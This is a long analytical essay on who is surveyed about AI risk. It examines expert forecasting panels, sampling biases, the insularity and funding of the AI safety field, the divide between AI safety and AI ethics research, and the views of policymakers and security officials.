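Results from the institute's panel make the choice of experts seem much less important. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts from 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists on questions such as how much of America's electricity AI will use in 2030 and what share of taxi-style rides will be in driverless cars. Comparing each pair of groups on 68 forecasts produced 32 statistically significant differences out of a possible 408, when chance alone would produce about 20. The researchers concluded that the four professions largely predict similar futures.

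The groups were fairly small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Groups with similar medians may also contain people who disagree with each other. The policy specialists included staff of AI Now and Data & Society, which study the social effects of existing systems, and of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks. If some of these people gave higher forecasts than the computer scientists and others gave lower ones, the two groups' medians could still be close. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the researchers found no evidence that profession explained this disagreement.

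Murphy and colleagues also checked for nonresponse bias by recording who had ties to effective altruism, a characteristic more closely related to people's opinions than age or employer. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and it has supported much work on existential risk. Their broad definition included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. People with these ties made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who replied, so they were more than twice as likely as others to take part. This supports the suspicion that people close to AI safety are keener to answer surveys about AI.

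When the team reduced this group's weight from 28% to 12%, the overall results barely changed. That is reassuring about the panel's published forecasts, but the group's views could still differ from everyone else's. If its members' answers to some question were 10 percentage points higher than the rest of the panel's, the reweighting would lower the average by only 1.6 points.

Answers can depend as much on when people are asked as on who is asked. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' increase of 0.39 in nine months was larger than the initial gap of 0.36 between the two groups.

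Agreement between groups does not make a forecast accurate either. In the spring 2026 forecast of software tasks, the median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. As described earlier, a new model came near these year-end figures before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left. All three groups had probably expected too little progress, and surveying more people from any of them would not have revealed the error.

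### Agreement on growth, disagreement on remedies

The comparisons between professions were about the progress and use of AI, while the large gaps between safety researchers and others were about catastrophe. People can agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about the consequences. We can examine this possibility more closely in a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, although it is about the economy.

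For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. After the team removed respondents who did not meet its criteria, 69 economists, 27 company staff and 25 policy researchers remained. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those on the original list. The team weighted their answers by experience and continent, which noticeably changed some long-range employment forecasts but left most results similar.

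The groups' median forecasts for annual US economic growth up to 2030 were all between 2.4% and 2.5%. The researchers then asked everyone to imagine that AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. On that assumption, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The median was 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for company staff and policy researchers combined. Twenty years of growth at 5.3% rather than 3.5% would make the economy about 40% larger.

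Who answered made little difference to the ordinary forecast and considerably more to the extreme one. Disagreement was larger within the groups than between them. Economists put the probability of slow AI progress at 39% on average, the public at 41% and superforecasters at 45%. Among company staff and policy researchers, even the middle half of the answers ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

Economists and the public differed most clearly on policy. Among economists, 72% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a government job guarantee. The public supported retraining and both broader measures. A legislature that consulted only the economists would get nearly the same growth forecast as one that consulted the public, but would hear much less support for guaranteed jobs.

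### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

In one of the panel's best-known results, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario over the slow and moderate ones as the best description of what had happened in AI. The rapid scenario included AI systems that write prize-worthy novels and develop cures for cancer. In the first version of their report, Murphy and colleagues instead described the result as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030.

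An expert's forecast of how a panel will vote is different from the probability she gives to the outcome. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it does not, so she forecasts a vote of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. Another expert might consider rapid progress impossible but expect 26% of the panel to overestimate progress and choose "rapid" anyway. Both would write down 26%, and readers could not recover their different beliefs from that number.

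The institute asked for forecasts of a vote because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but it can count votes and reward those who predicted them well. Two readers pointed out the problem in late 2025, and the institute corrected its report, which now gives 23% as the average expert's forecast of the vote. One superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question, and others may have done the same.

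The flaw also undermines a comparison between groups. The public's average for the rapid scenario was 26% and the experts' was 23%, although the public expected slower progress on most other questions. If members of the public were more likely to give their own probability and experts were more likely to predict votes, the difference has no clear meaning. The broader finding that professions differ little does not depend on this question, because it was one of 18 and not all the others have the same flaw.

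### What lay people would add

The public tends to expect less from AI than experts do, and to worry more about it. Murphy and colleagues found that the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts they compared, and more in 21%. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

For risks, the difference is reversed. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 120 machine-learning authors and 400 registered US voters to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from privacy violations to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more harmful, and were more inclined to want slower AI development. Both groups generally rated existential risks as less likely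 than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. More than half of each group wanted international organisations to manage the risks.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were too alarmed or the experts too complacent. The experts are also a doubtful benchmark, since only 1.5% of the 8,000 authors contacted took part in the study.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the public was still more pessimistic than experts. Only 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely than the public to think that AI will make people better at solving problems (72.7% to 48.6%). But about two-thirds of each group expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

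The answer also depends on which members of the public researchers ask. In 2024, Pew found that 17% of the public and 56% of experts expected a positive effect. The institute's figure for experts was almost the same, but its figure for the public was far higher. Opinion may have changed between the surveys. But Pew's sample of the public was representative, whereas the institute recruited mainly people who had shown unusual commitment to its earlier research projects, and weighted their answers by characteristics such as age, income and political party. Like the volunteers who answer too many surveys, people who enjoy forecasting studies may differ from the rest of the public in ways that such weights cannot correct.

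Adding lay people to an expert sample would therefore tend to lower its forecasts of progress and raise its estimates of harm. How much each changed would depend largely on how many lay people the researchers chose to add. If Pew had simply pooled its 1,013 experts with its 5,410 members of the public, it would have reported that about 23% of respondents expected a positive effect, which is far below the experts' figure and above the public's.

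## Why do critics and social scientists have little weight in AI safety research?

Researchers who survey experts on AI risk find them through author lists, conference programmes and staff pages, so their samples depend on whom reviewers, employers and funders have already chosen. Pew reached some critics of AI's present harms by adding ethics conferences to its list. Researchers who want specialists in catastrophic risk have to recruit largely from AI safety, where critics and social scientists have had little standing.

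A researcher comes to be seen as an expert as journals accept her papers, laboratories hire her and colleagues cite her. The people who make these decisions apply shared standards of evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes such standards as rules for when researchers should accept, share or challenge a claim. Someone who works by different rules may know a great deal about a subject and still not count as an expert on it. For example, an anthropologist who spends a year watching benefits officers use a risk-scoring program could learn why they override it, but a reviewer who expects a score on a standard test might see no result in her paper.

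In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the boundary of a field also affects what researchers read, whom they work with and who takes part in political debate as an expert.

People inside computing can also come to feel that they don't count. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) analysed 16 hours of their own conversations about becoming critical AI researchers. They recalled an introductory course that had them build a model of insurance risk from medical records, after first deleting people with unusual records as "noise". They noticed that they belonged to the groups they were deleting. A discussion question raised the ethical problem, but they still had to delete the records because a program graded the work. The episode shows how a course can acknowledge an objection without letting it affect the work. However, three people's chosen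 memories cannot show how common this is, and their subject is computing in general, not AI safety.

### Four ways into the field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University examined how AI safety recruits its members in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). They describe the field as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards of evidence, and whose claims to knowledge influence policy. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the team studied web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

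The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence, finds the forums and takes a job at a technology company. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most real recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, and that some had studied philosophy. Many had read the same few books, he said, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The careers site 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, advised readers to choose problems that are important, solvable and neglected, and listed jobs at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sociologists of work could apply for these jobs, but they are less likely to have come across the site.

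Some of the filtering is explicit. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, an open forum, and on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, even people who work on alignment professionally must gain "significant trust" from existing members to join the second forum, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

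Forecasting favours people willing to state their beliefs as dates and probabilities. A historian who thinks the outcome depends on political choices nobody has made yet may refuse to give a number. The people who take part are often already close to the field, as on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also affect what work people think is worth doing. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. That person would be even less willing to spend three years on fieldwork in a hospital.

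Safety researchers often publish their papers on the forums without peer review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual machine-learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy. Conference review makes authors answer people they did not choose, though even the fastest conferences take about three months and some overworked reviewers leave the reviewing to ChatGPT.

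Navaie checked ten alignment papers for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to make the system fail, and found none, though nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously. If outsiders rarely test a result, its reputation depends on what insiders think of it. With so few papers, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Navaie also did the checking alone and did not compare these papers with others in machine learning, which might have done no better.

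Prize competitions seem to be the easiest way for outsiders to enter the field, since organisers can judge an entry without knowing who wrote it. Recent ones have offered $250,000 for ways of measuring AI safety and $25,000 for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, so some invite work from the humanities. But the organisers choose the question and the judges, and most entrants earn nothing for their time. People who already read AI safety forums are also more likely to hear about a prize.

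Together, these filters favour people with technical training, free time and friends in the field, even if nobody dislikes critics or social scientists.

Ahmed's team may have found a more closely knit community than a broader search would have. They began with grants from the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and effective altruist Sam Bankman-Fried, which led them to many effective altruists. The team did not study AI ethics or other neighbouring fields in the same depth, so its work cannot show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Ahmed told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were earnest, and that not all of them considered themselves effective altruists.

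### One foundation and its neighbours

Many of the people and organisations in this community depend on the same funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to recipients "navigating transformative AI", including charities, universities and individuals, according to a Transformer article on the foundation's influence. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Under its old name, the foundation paid for the AI Impacts survey, a leading survey of opinion about AI risk.

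In her article, Celia Ford uses METR, a charity that tests advanced AI models, to illustrate how organisations' staff overlap. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people who used to work at Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

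Ford's sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties can still make it harder for an unusual project to find support. Suppose a sociologist has a 20% chance of persuading any one funder. The chance of persuading at least one of ten is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) if they judge independently, but only 20% if they all rely on the same adviser.

People who share funders do not always agree. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model, "misguided". He attributed its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. People in the field do criticise its priorities, but this dispute was between two technical approaches.

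Ford does not say how much other funders spent, so the $205 million figure cannot show how concentrated the funding was. It is also unclear whether social scientists would have more money if the foundation had less influence. Ford notes that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so without private donors there might have been less research of every kind.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

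The field of AI ethics includes many of the critics who think present harms are neglected. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often its members write papers with safety researchers. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 with ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not really about either field, which left 6,442.

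The pair scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. A paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. About 45% of the papers scored 1 because they contained only safety terms, and 46% scored 0 because they contained only ethics terms. The remaining 9.5% contained both. The pair scored authors in the same way, based on all their papers.

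The researchers then linked any two people who had written a paper together, leaving out everyone with only one paper. In this network, 83.1% of the links connected two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure would be about 50% if the two fields were the same size and people chose co-authors regardless of field. Network researchers call the tendency to associate with similar people homophily.

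High homophily can also arise by chance, so Roytburg and Miller compared the network with two null models, which show what it would look like if field made no difference. The first model keeps all the links but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The second keeps each author's number of links but randomly redraws who is linked to whom. Homophily was significantly lower in both models than in the actual network.

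These tests don't account for a weakness in the labels. A joint paper counts towards the scores of everyone who wrote it, which makes co-authors look alike. For example, a fairness researcher might write one ethics paper and then two papers about misbehaving AI agents with a safety researcher. Most of her search terms would then come from safety papers, so she could count as a safety author, and her collaboration across the fields would count as one within safety. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the null model but not from the real network, so the real network would look more divided even if people had ignored field when choosing co-authors. A fairer test would label each author using only the papers written without the co-author in question.

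Keywords are also a crude way to sort research. Ethics researchers tend to say "transparency" and safety researchers "interpretability", though both may want to know why a model gave a particular answer. Of the 4,564 people with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Some may have mentioned the other field only in passing, but this much overlap makes it unlikely that the two groups are entirely separate.

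The study's other well-known result is that a few people connect the two fields. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the detailed results are about authors. The researchers paired safety authors with ethics authors, found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting the two authors in each pair, and calculated how many of these chains ran through the authors with the most links.

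| Chains running through | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The most connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

The 88.1% is therefore weak evidence that safety and ethics research are separate. When the labels were shuffled, which is like dividing authors by surname, the top 5% still carried about 86% of the connections between the two groups. Most co-authorship networks depend on a few prolific people. Better evidence of separation is that only 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, although the weakness in the labels affects this comparison too.

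There is probably a divide, but 83.1% is not a precise measure of it. We can also learn little from this figure about social scientists, because the study covers only computing conferences. It leaves out economists who publish only in economics journals and safety researchers who write only for LessWrong.

### Why so few researchers study people

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked safety and ethics researchers about one part of social science, "human research", meaning the collection of data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Their 93 survey respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 who took a sociotechnical approach, 25 who worked on governance and 10 who worked on ethical theory. They also interviewed 17 of the respondents.

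Respondents rated different ways of studying four risks, including human extinction and the loss of skills. Sociotechnical researchers rated human research 0.74 points above other methods for serious risks that were already present. The preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and 0.33 points weaker for future risks. These estimates suggest that technical researchers favoured human research by about 0.4 points for a serious present risk and had almost no preference for a serious future risk, such as extinction.

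Researchers in every discipline said they would value doing more human research than they currently did, so they did not hold it in contempt. But the sample probably leaves out the strongest sceptics, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and people with no interest in human research had little reason to answer a survey about it. The team all do such research themselves and tend to treat a lower rating of it as a failure to appreciate its worth.

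Technical researchers gave some good reasons for caution, and others shared them. One governance specialist said that existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. A company researcher said that developers update their models too often for anyone to test each version on people. Other objections came from unfamiliarity. One technical student thought interview evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. On a scale from 0 to 4, technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods at 1.9 as an obstacle to their own human research, compared with 0.87 among sociotechnical researchers.

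Practical obstacles mattered more. The average rating was 2.6 for lack of time, 2.3 for lack of money and 1.8 for difficulty in finding participants, with no significant differences between disciplines. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI, but abandoned it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are extreme examples, but the difference gives young researchers who need several publications to get a job a reason to choose the cheaper kind. The second interviewee had a colleague who ran large studies with human participants and wanted to return to computer benchmarks, which can give a good result in a few months.

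Training reinforces the problem because students learn methods from their supervisors, and several interviewees' supervisors opposed research with people or saw no value in it. One doctoral student planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies with people because she feared that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Yet survey respondents rated career damage as an obstacle at only 0.93 out of 4 on average. Career damage may be a severe problem for a few people, or those it affected most may have been more willing to be interviewed.

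Bo and colleagues recommend grants that reflect the cost of working with people, and joint supervision across departments. They also warn against "human-washing", in which researchers add a few participants to make a weak study look well founded.

Better support for research with human participants would not necessarily bring in many social scientists. A computer scientist can run an experiment with users without reading any sociology, and a historian of regulation or an economist who analyses payroll records may never collect data directly from people.

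### A charge about the field's origins

Some critics think the field is narrow because of the ideas it grew from. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the philosopher Émile Torres make this argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which aims to enhance human beings through technology; effective altruism; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements helped inspire the effort to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. In their view, prejudices about whose lives are worth most have survived, and organisations use the language of safety to avoid answering for the harm they do. They recommend building systems for defined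 tasks because engineers can test such systems properly.

Ahmed, who relayed a version of this charge to Overthink, gave an example from *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom considers what might happen if parents selected embryos for particular traits. Disabled people and others whom eugenicists targeted may see this as a reason to avoid a field that treats the book as essential reading.

An idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced correlation, which Field used to relate researchers' knowledge of AI safety to their worry about it. Correlation works regardless of Galton's opinions. Likewise, engineers can test whether an AI system deceives its users without knowing what its developers think about the far future.

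The worry about losing control of machines is also older than most of the movements on the list. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people.

Another reply is that the charge treats too many people alike. In a comment on Ford's article in Transformer, one reader complained that Gebru, Torres and the linguist Emily Bender often fail to separate what motivates individuals from what a movement or a company rewards. Ahmed's interviews partly support this objection, since not everyone she met shared the philosophy. The charge also fits companies trying to build AGI better than it fits people who want them to stop. Ahmed said the people who want them to stop are not particularly well funded. Gebru criticises these people too, because she thinks their warnings make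 AI systems seem more powerful than they are.

The charge is more persuasive when it concerns values. No experiment can answer the ethical question of how much a possible person in the year 3000 matters compared with someone who loses a job today. If most people in a field learned their answer from the same few books, they may stop noticing that it is open to dispute. Gebru and Torres can therefore help explain why some critics stay away and why the field's priorities looked obvious to its members, but they give much less reason to reject a particular finding about how AI systems behave.

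### Dismissed as fringe

Safety researchers explain their isolation differently, saying that universities rejected them first. Krueger told Transformer that, until quite recently, most academics regarded researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

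The forums, fellowships and private grants let people study a question that few departments would support. The academics who turned them away seem to have been mainly computer scientists, but the institutions that developed instead had few places for sociologists either.

The original reason for staying apart has weakened. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications as it had three years earlier. But the separation can persist through hiring habits. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Ford that it is much easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. Any busy employer might say the same, but in a small field with few social scientists, this preference means that few will join.

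Academics and the AI safety community now distrust each other. One of the technical researchers interviewed by Bo and colleagues suspected that people in AI safety look down on universities because they think much of the good research has come from elsewhere. Krueger has written that confident but unsupported claims on LessWrong lead established academics to think its users don't know what they are talking about. Safety researchers have made similar criticisms of their own movement. Those interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said its mistakes included too little independent thought and neglect of policy.

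Several readers told Transformer that Ford's picture was out of date. They pointed out that training programmes now recruit outside effective altruism, that most MATS scholars publish at a main conference, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants and tried to attract traditional academics. One doubted that a fair comparison would show universities to be less insular, though nobody seems to have made one. Some of these readers work in the field. Most of their examples concern technical researchers from universities, and a field can admit many more computer scientists without giving social scientists any more influence.

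### Would a wider definition let more people in?

Like Lazar and Nelson, Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to change what "AI safety" means. They propose that a project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any kind of harm from AI systems. They note that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice treat work on bias, privacy or concentrated corporate power as marginal. Under this definition, someone who studies discrimination in hiring software would be a safety researcher, and officials consulting the field would have a reason to hear from her.

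Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make a related argument in *AI Safety for Everyone*, drawing on a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. They worry that equating safety with existential risk shuts out people who work on other dangers, misleads the public, and gives anyone who doubts the risk of extinction a reason to resist safety measures in general. Much of the research they reviewed concerned ordinary faults in existing systems. The largest group of papers dealt with "noise and outliers", such as a program that misreads an image because of a few unusual pixels.

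Their search method made a broad result likely. They looked for papers about AI that contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and engineers use "robust" for many kinds of reliability problems. They also left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the work on existential risk appears. Their review shows that people have long studied AI safety without discussing extinction, but it cannot show who has influence in the community that Ahmed's team described. The review also covers mostly technical work, so a field defined this way could still contain few social scientists.

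A new definition of safety research would not redirect much money by itself. Coefficient Giving describes what it supports as "navigating transformative AI", and a study of biased hiring software might not qualify even if everyone called it safety research.

Shared meetings give people a chance to work together without first agreeing on what to call their field. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds an annual conference for both AI safety and AI ethics, where Bo and colleagues found most of their participants. In their survey, 77 of the 93 respondents placed themselves in more than one research area. Interviewees were glad the conference existed, but one said "the safety groups have money and presence" there. Another thought the opportunities for the two fields to meet "didn't quite work this year".

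## Who advises governments on AI risk, and what do policymakers themselves think?

Unlike the other groups missing from expert surveys, policymakers already have power over AI. Legislators can vote on laws, and officials can decide what regulators inspect. Policymakers, or at least their aides, read studies of AI risk or summaries of them, but researchers seldom ask policymakers for their own estimates. Few of the experts on the Delphi panel or in Pew's survey worked in government.

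### Surveys of elected politicians

Few surveys of politicians deal with AI, and most of those cover regulation and everyday effects rather than catastrophe. The most detailed is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT.

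Most of these officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050. Nearly half expected fewer jobs in their community, and 17% expected more. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Over the same period, support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with the largest increase among Republicans. Only 30% of the officials felt informed enough to make decisions about AI.

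Only 24% of the policymakers surveyed thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, a smaller share than among the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, while 76% favored retraining. Forecasters should probably ask more politicians before assuming that governments would respond to mass unemployment with a basic income.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of less than 2%. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Given a choice of two statements, 73% picked the one calling AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one saying these risks would not be too hard to address.

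The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. Trade unions were not an option, so legislators who wanted to hear from them could only rank "civil society and advocacy groups" higher. The survey therefore does not measure how much weight legislators give to workers' representatives.

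In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed just over 100 members of Parliament in 2023 for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* that 44% felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, while 27% felt more pessimistic. Only 9% expected its effects to be fairly distributed across society. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) found that 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

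Members of the US Congress are harder to survey, so the journalist Anusha Mathur classified them by their public statements and the bills they had proposed. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* covers 256 of the 535 members. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Mathur emailed every member to check the classification, and about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", many after anxious calls and messages from their press staff. Her figures describe the positions members want voters and donors to see. An anonymous survey might find a smaller or larger difference between the parties.

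Polls on Capitol Hill tend to be about legislation. In April 2026, 11% of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before its term ended. People in Congress are well placed to make this forecast. Survey designers who ask AI researchers how dangerous AI will be under weak regulation could also ask congressional aides how likely weak regulation is.

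### Security officials on losing control of AI

Officials gave probabilities of disaster in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, invited 350 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, and 111 completed the questionnaire. Most respondents (87%) were current or former members of the US government, including retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council.

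The median respondent saw a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen, according to Mauro's (2026) summary in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. That is inconsistent with her own figures, in which half of the respondents put the chance at 33% or less.

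It is also unclear what respondents meant by losing control. While 87% gave it at least a 10% chance, only one in four thought a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 was that likely. More than half must therefore think that AI could well escape human control without causing a global catastrophe, at least by mid-century. Some may have imagined one program that ignores a command to stop, and others a permanent loss of power over the future.

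Of the people who answered both questions, 61% rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. This figure includes people who gave the same level for both, so the share who think the risk is too high may be smaller.

Sixty-three per cent of respondents predicted "AGI-like" systems by 2032. Their forecasts were much closer to those of guests at the Summit on Existential Security than to those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Selection could explain part of this. The think tank recruited through professional networks, 85% of respondents worked on AI risks or opportunities, and a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, supported the project. The team warns that people who consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented.

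Researchers need contacts to reach such people. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the survey's authors, said at the launch that her organisation had found security officials very difficult to reach in the past.

Respondents broadly agreed that the government lacks technical expertise and relies on companies whose claims it cannot check. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they feared regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to supervise it. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how Congress similarly relies on industry briefings and outside fellows. Some policymakers also consult AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier, which puts it level with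 experts and web searches.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments that want independent advice have set up their own expert bodies. The governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a regular review of the evidence on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the review. The table shows the contributors listed in its second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

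| Group | Size | Members | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 33 people | 18 from universities and research institutes, 12 from think tanks and specialist AI organisations, 2 independent, 1 from a British government research agency | Write the text with the chair and have full discretion over it |
| Senior advisers | 24 people | About 17 computer scientists and engineers; the others include an economist, a sociologist, a political scientist and lawyers | Review a full draft |
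| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 nominees | One each from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Give technical feedback on a full draft |
| Outside reviewers | 48 organisations | 30 under "civil society", 18 under "industry" | Review a full draft |

The list gives the writers' employers but not their disciplines, so it doesn't show exactly how many are social scientists. Social scientists are clearly a minority among the senior advisers, though the economist in that group, Daron Acemoglu, is a Nobel laureate who studies how technology affects wages and jobs.

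Critics are better represented here than in many opinion surveys. The senior advisers include Thomas Dietterich, who refused to take the AI Impacts survey, and Alondra Nelson, who called in *Science* for a wider definition of AI safety. One of the writers, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, objects to equating AI safety with existential risk.

No trade union appears among the writers' employers or the outside reviewers, but the "civil society" reviewers include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. Five of the civil society reviewers, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also had an employee on the writing team, which makes them less independent reviewers.

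Governments choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, but they don't control the report's text. The writers consider the panel's comments and use them "where appropriate", whereas governments approve the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's summaries for policymakers line by line. The looser arrangement protects the writers from a government that dislikes a finding, but it also means that no government has formally accepted the report's contents.

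A British government notice from July 2025, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*, lists the job titles of 31 nominees. Nineteen worked for a government, a public agency or an international organisation, six for universities or research institutes, and two for companies, one of them Sony. The other four are hard to classify, partly because the notice lists the Korean nominee with the Nigerian nominee's title. Officials make up a far larger share of this panel than of the Delphi panel, but they comment on other people's evidence and do not publish their own estimates.

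In July 2025, the panel had a United States nominee from the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries but not the United States, so the government best placed to regulate OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has no nominee on the panel.

### The United Nations panel

The UN chose its scientific panel on AI by open application. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in the autumn of 2025, and in February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 of them for three years on the recommendation of Secretary-General António Guterres. Guterres says in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. They looked for outstanding expertise, a range of disciplines, and a balance of regions and sexes, according to the UN's FAQ. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two members of any nationality.

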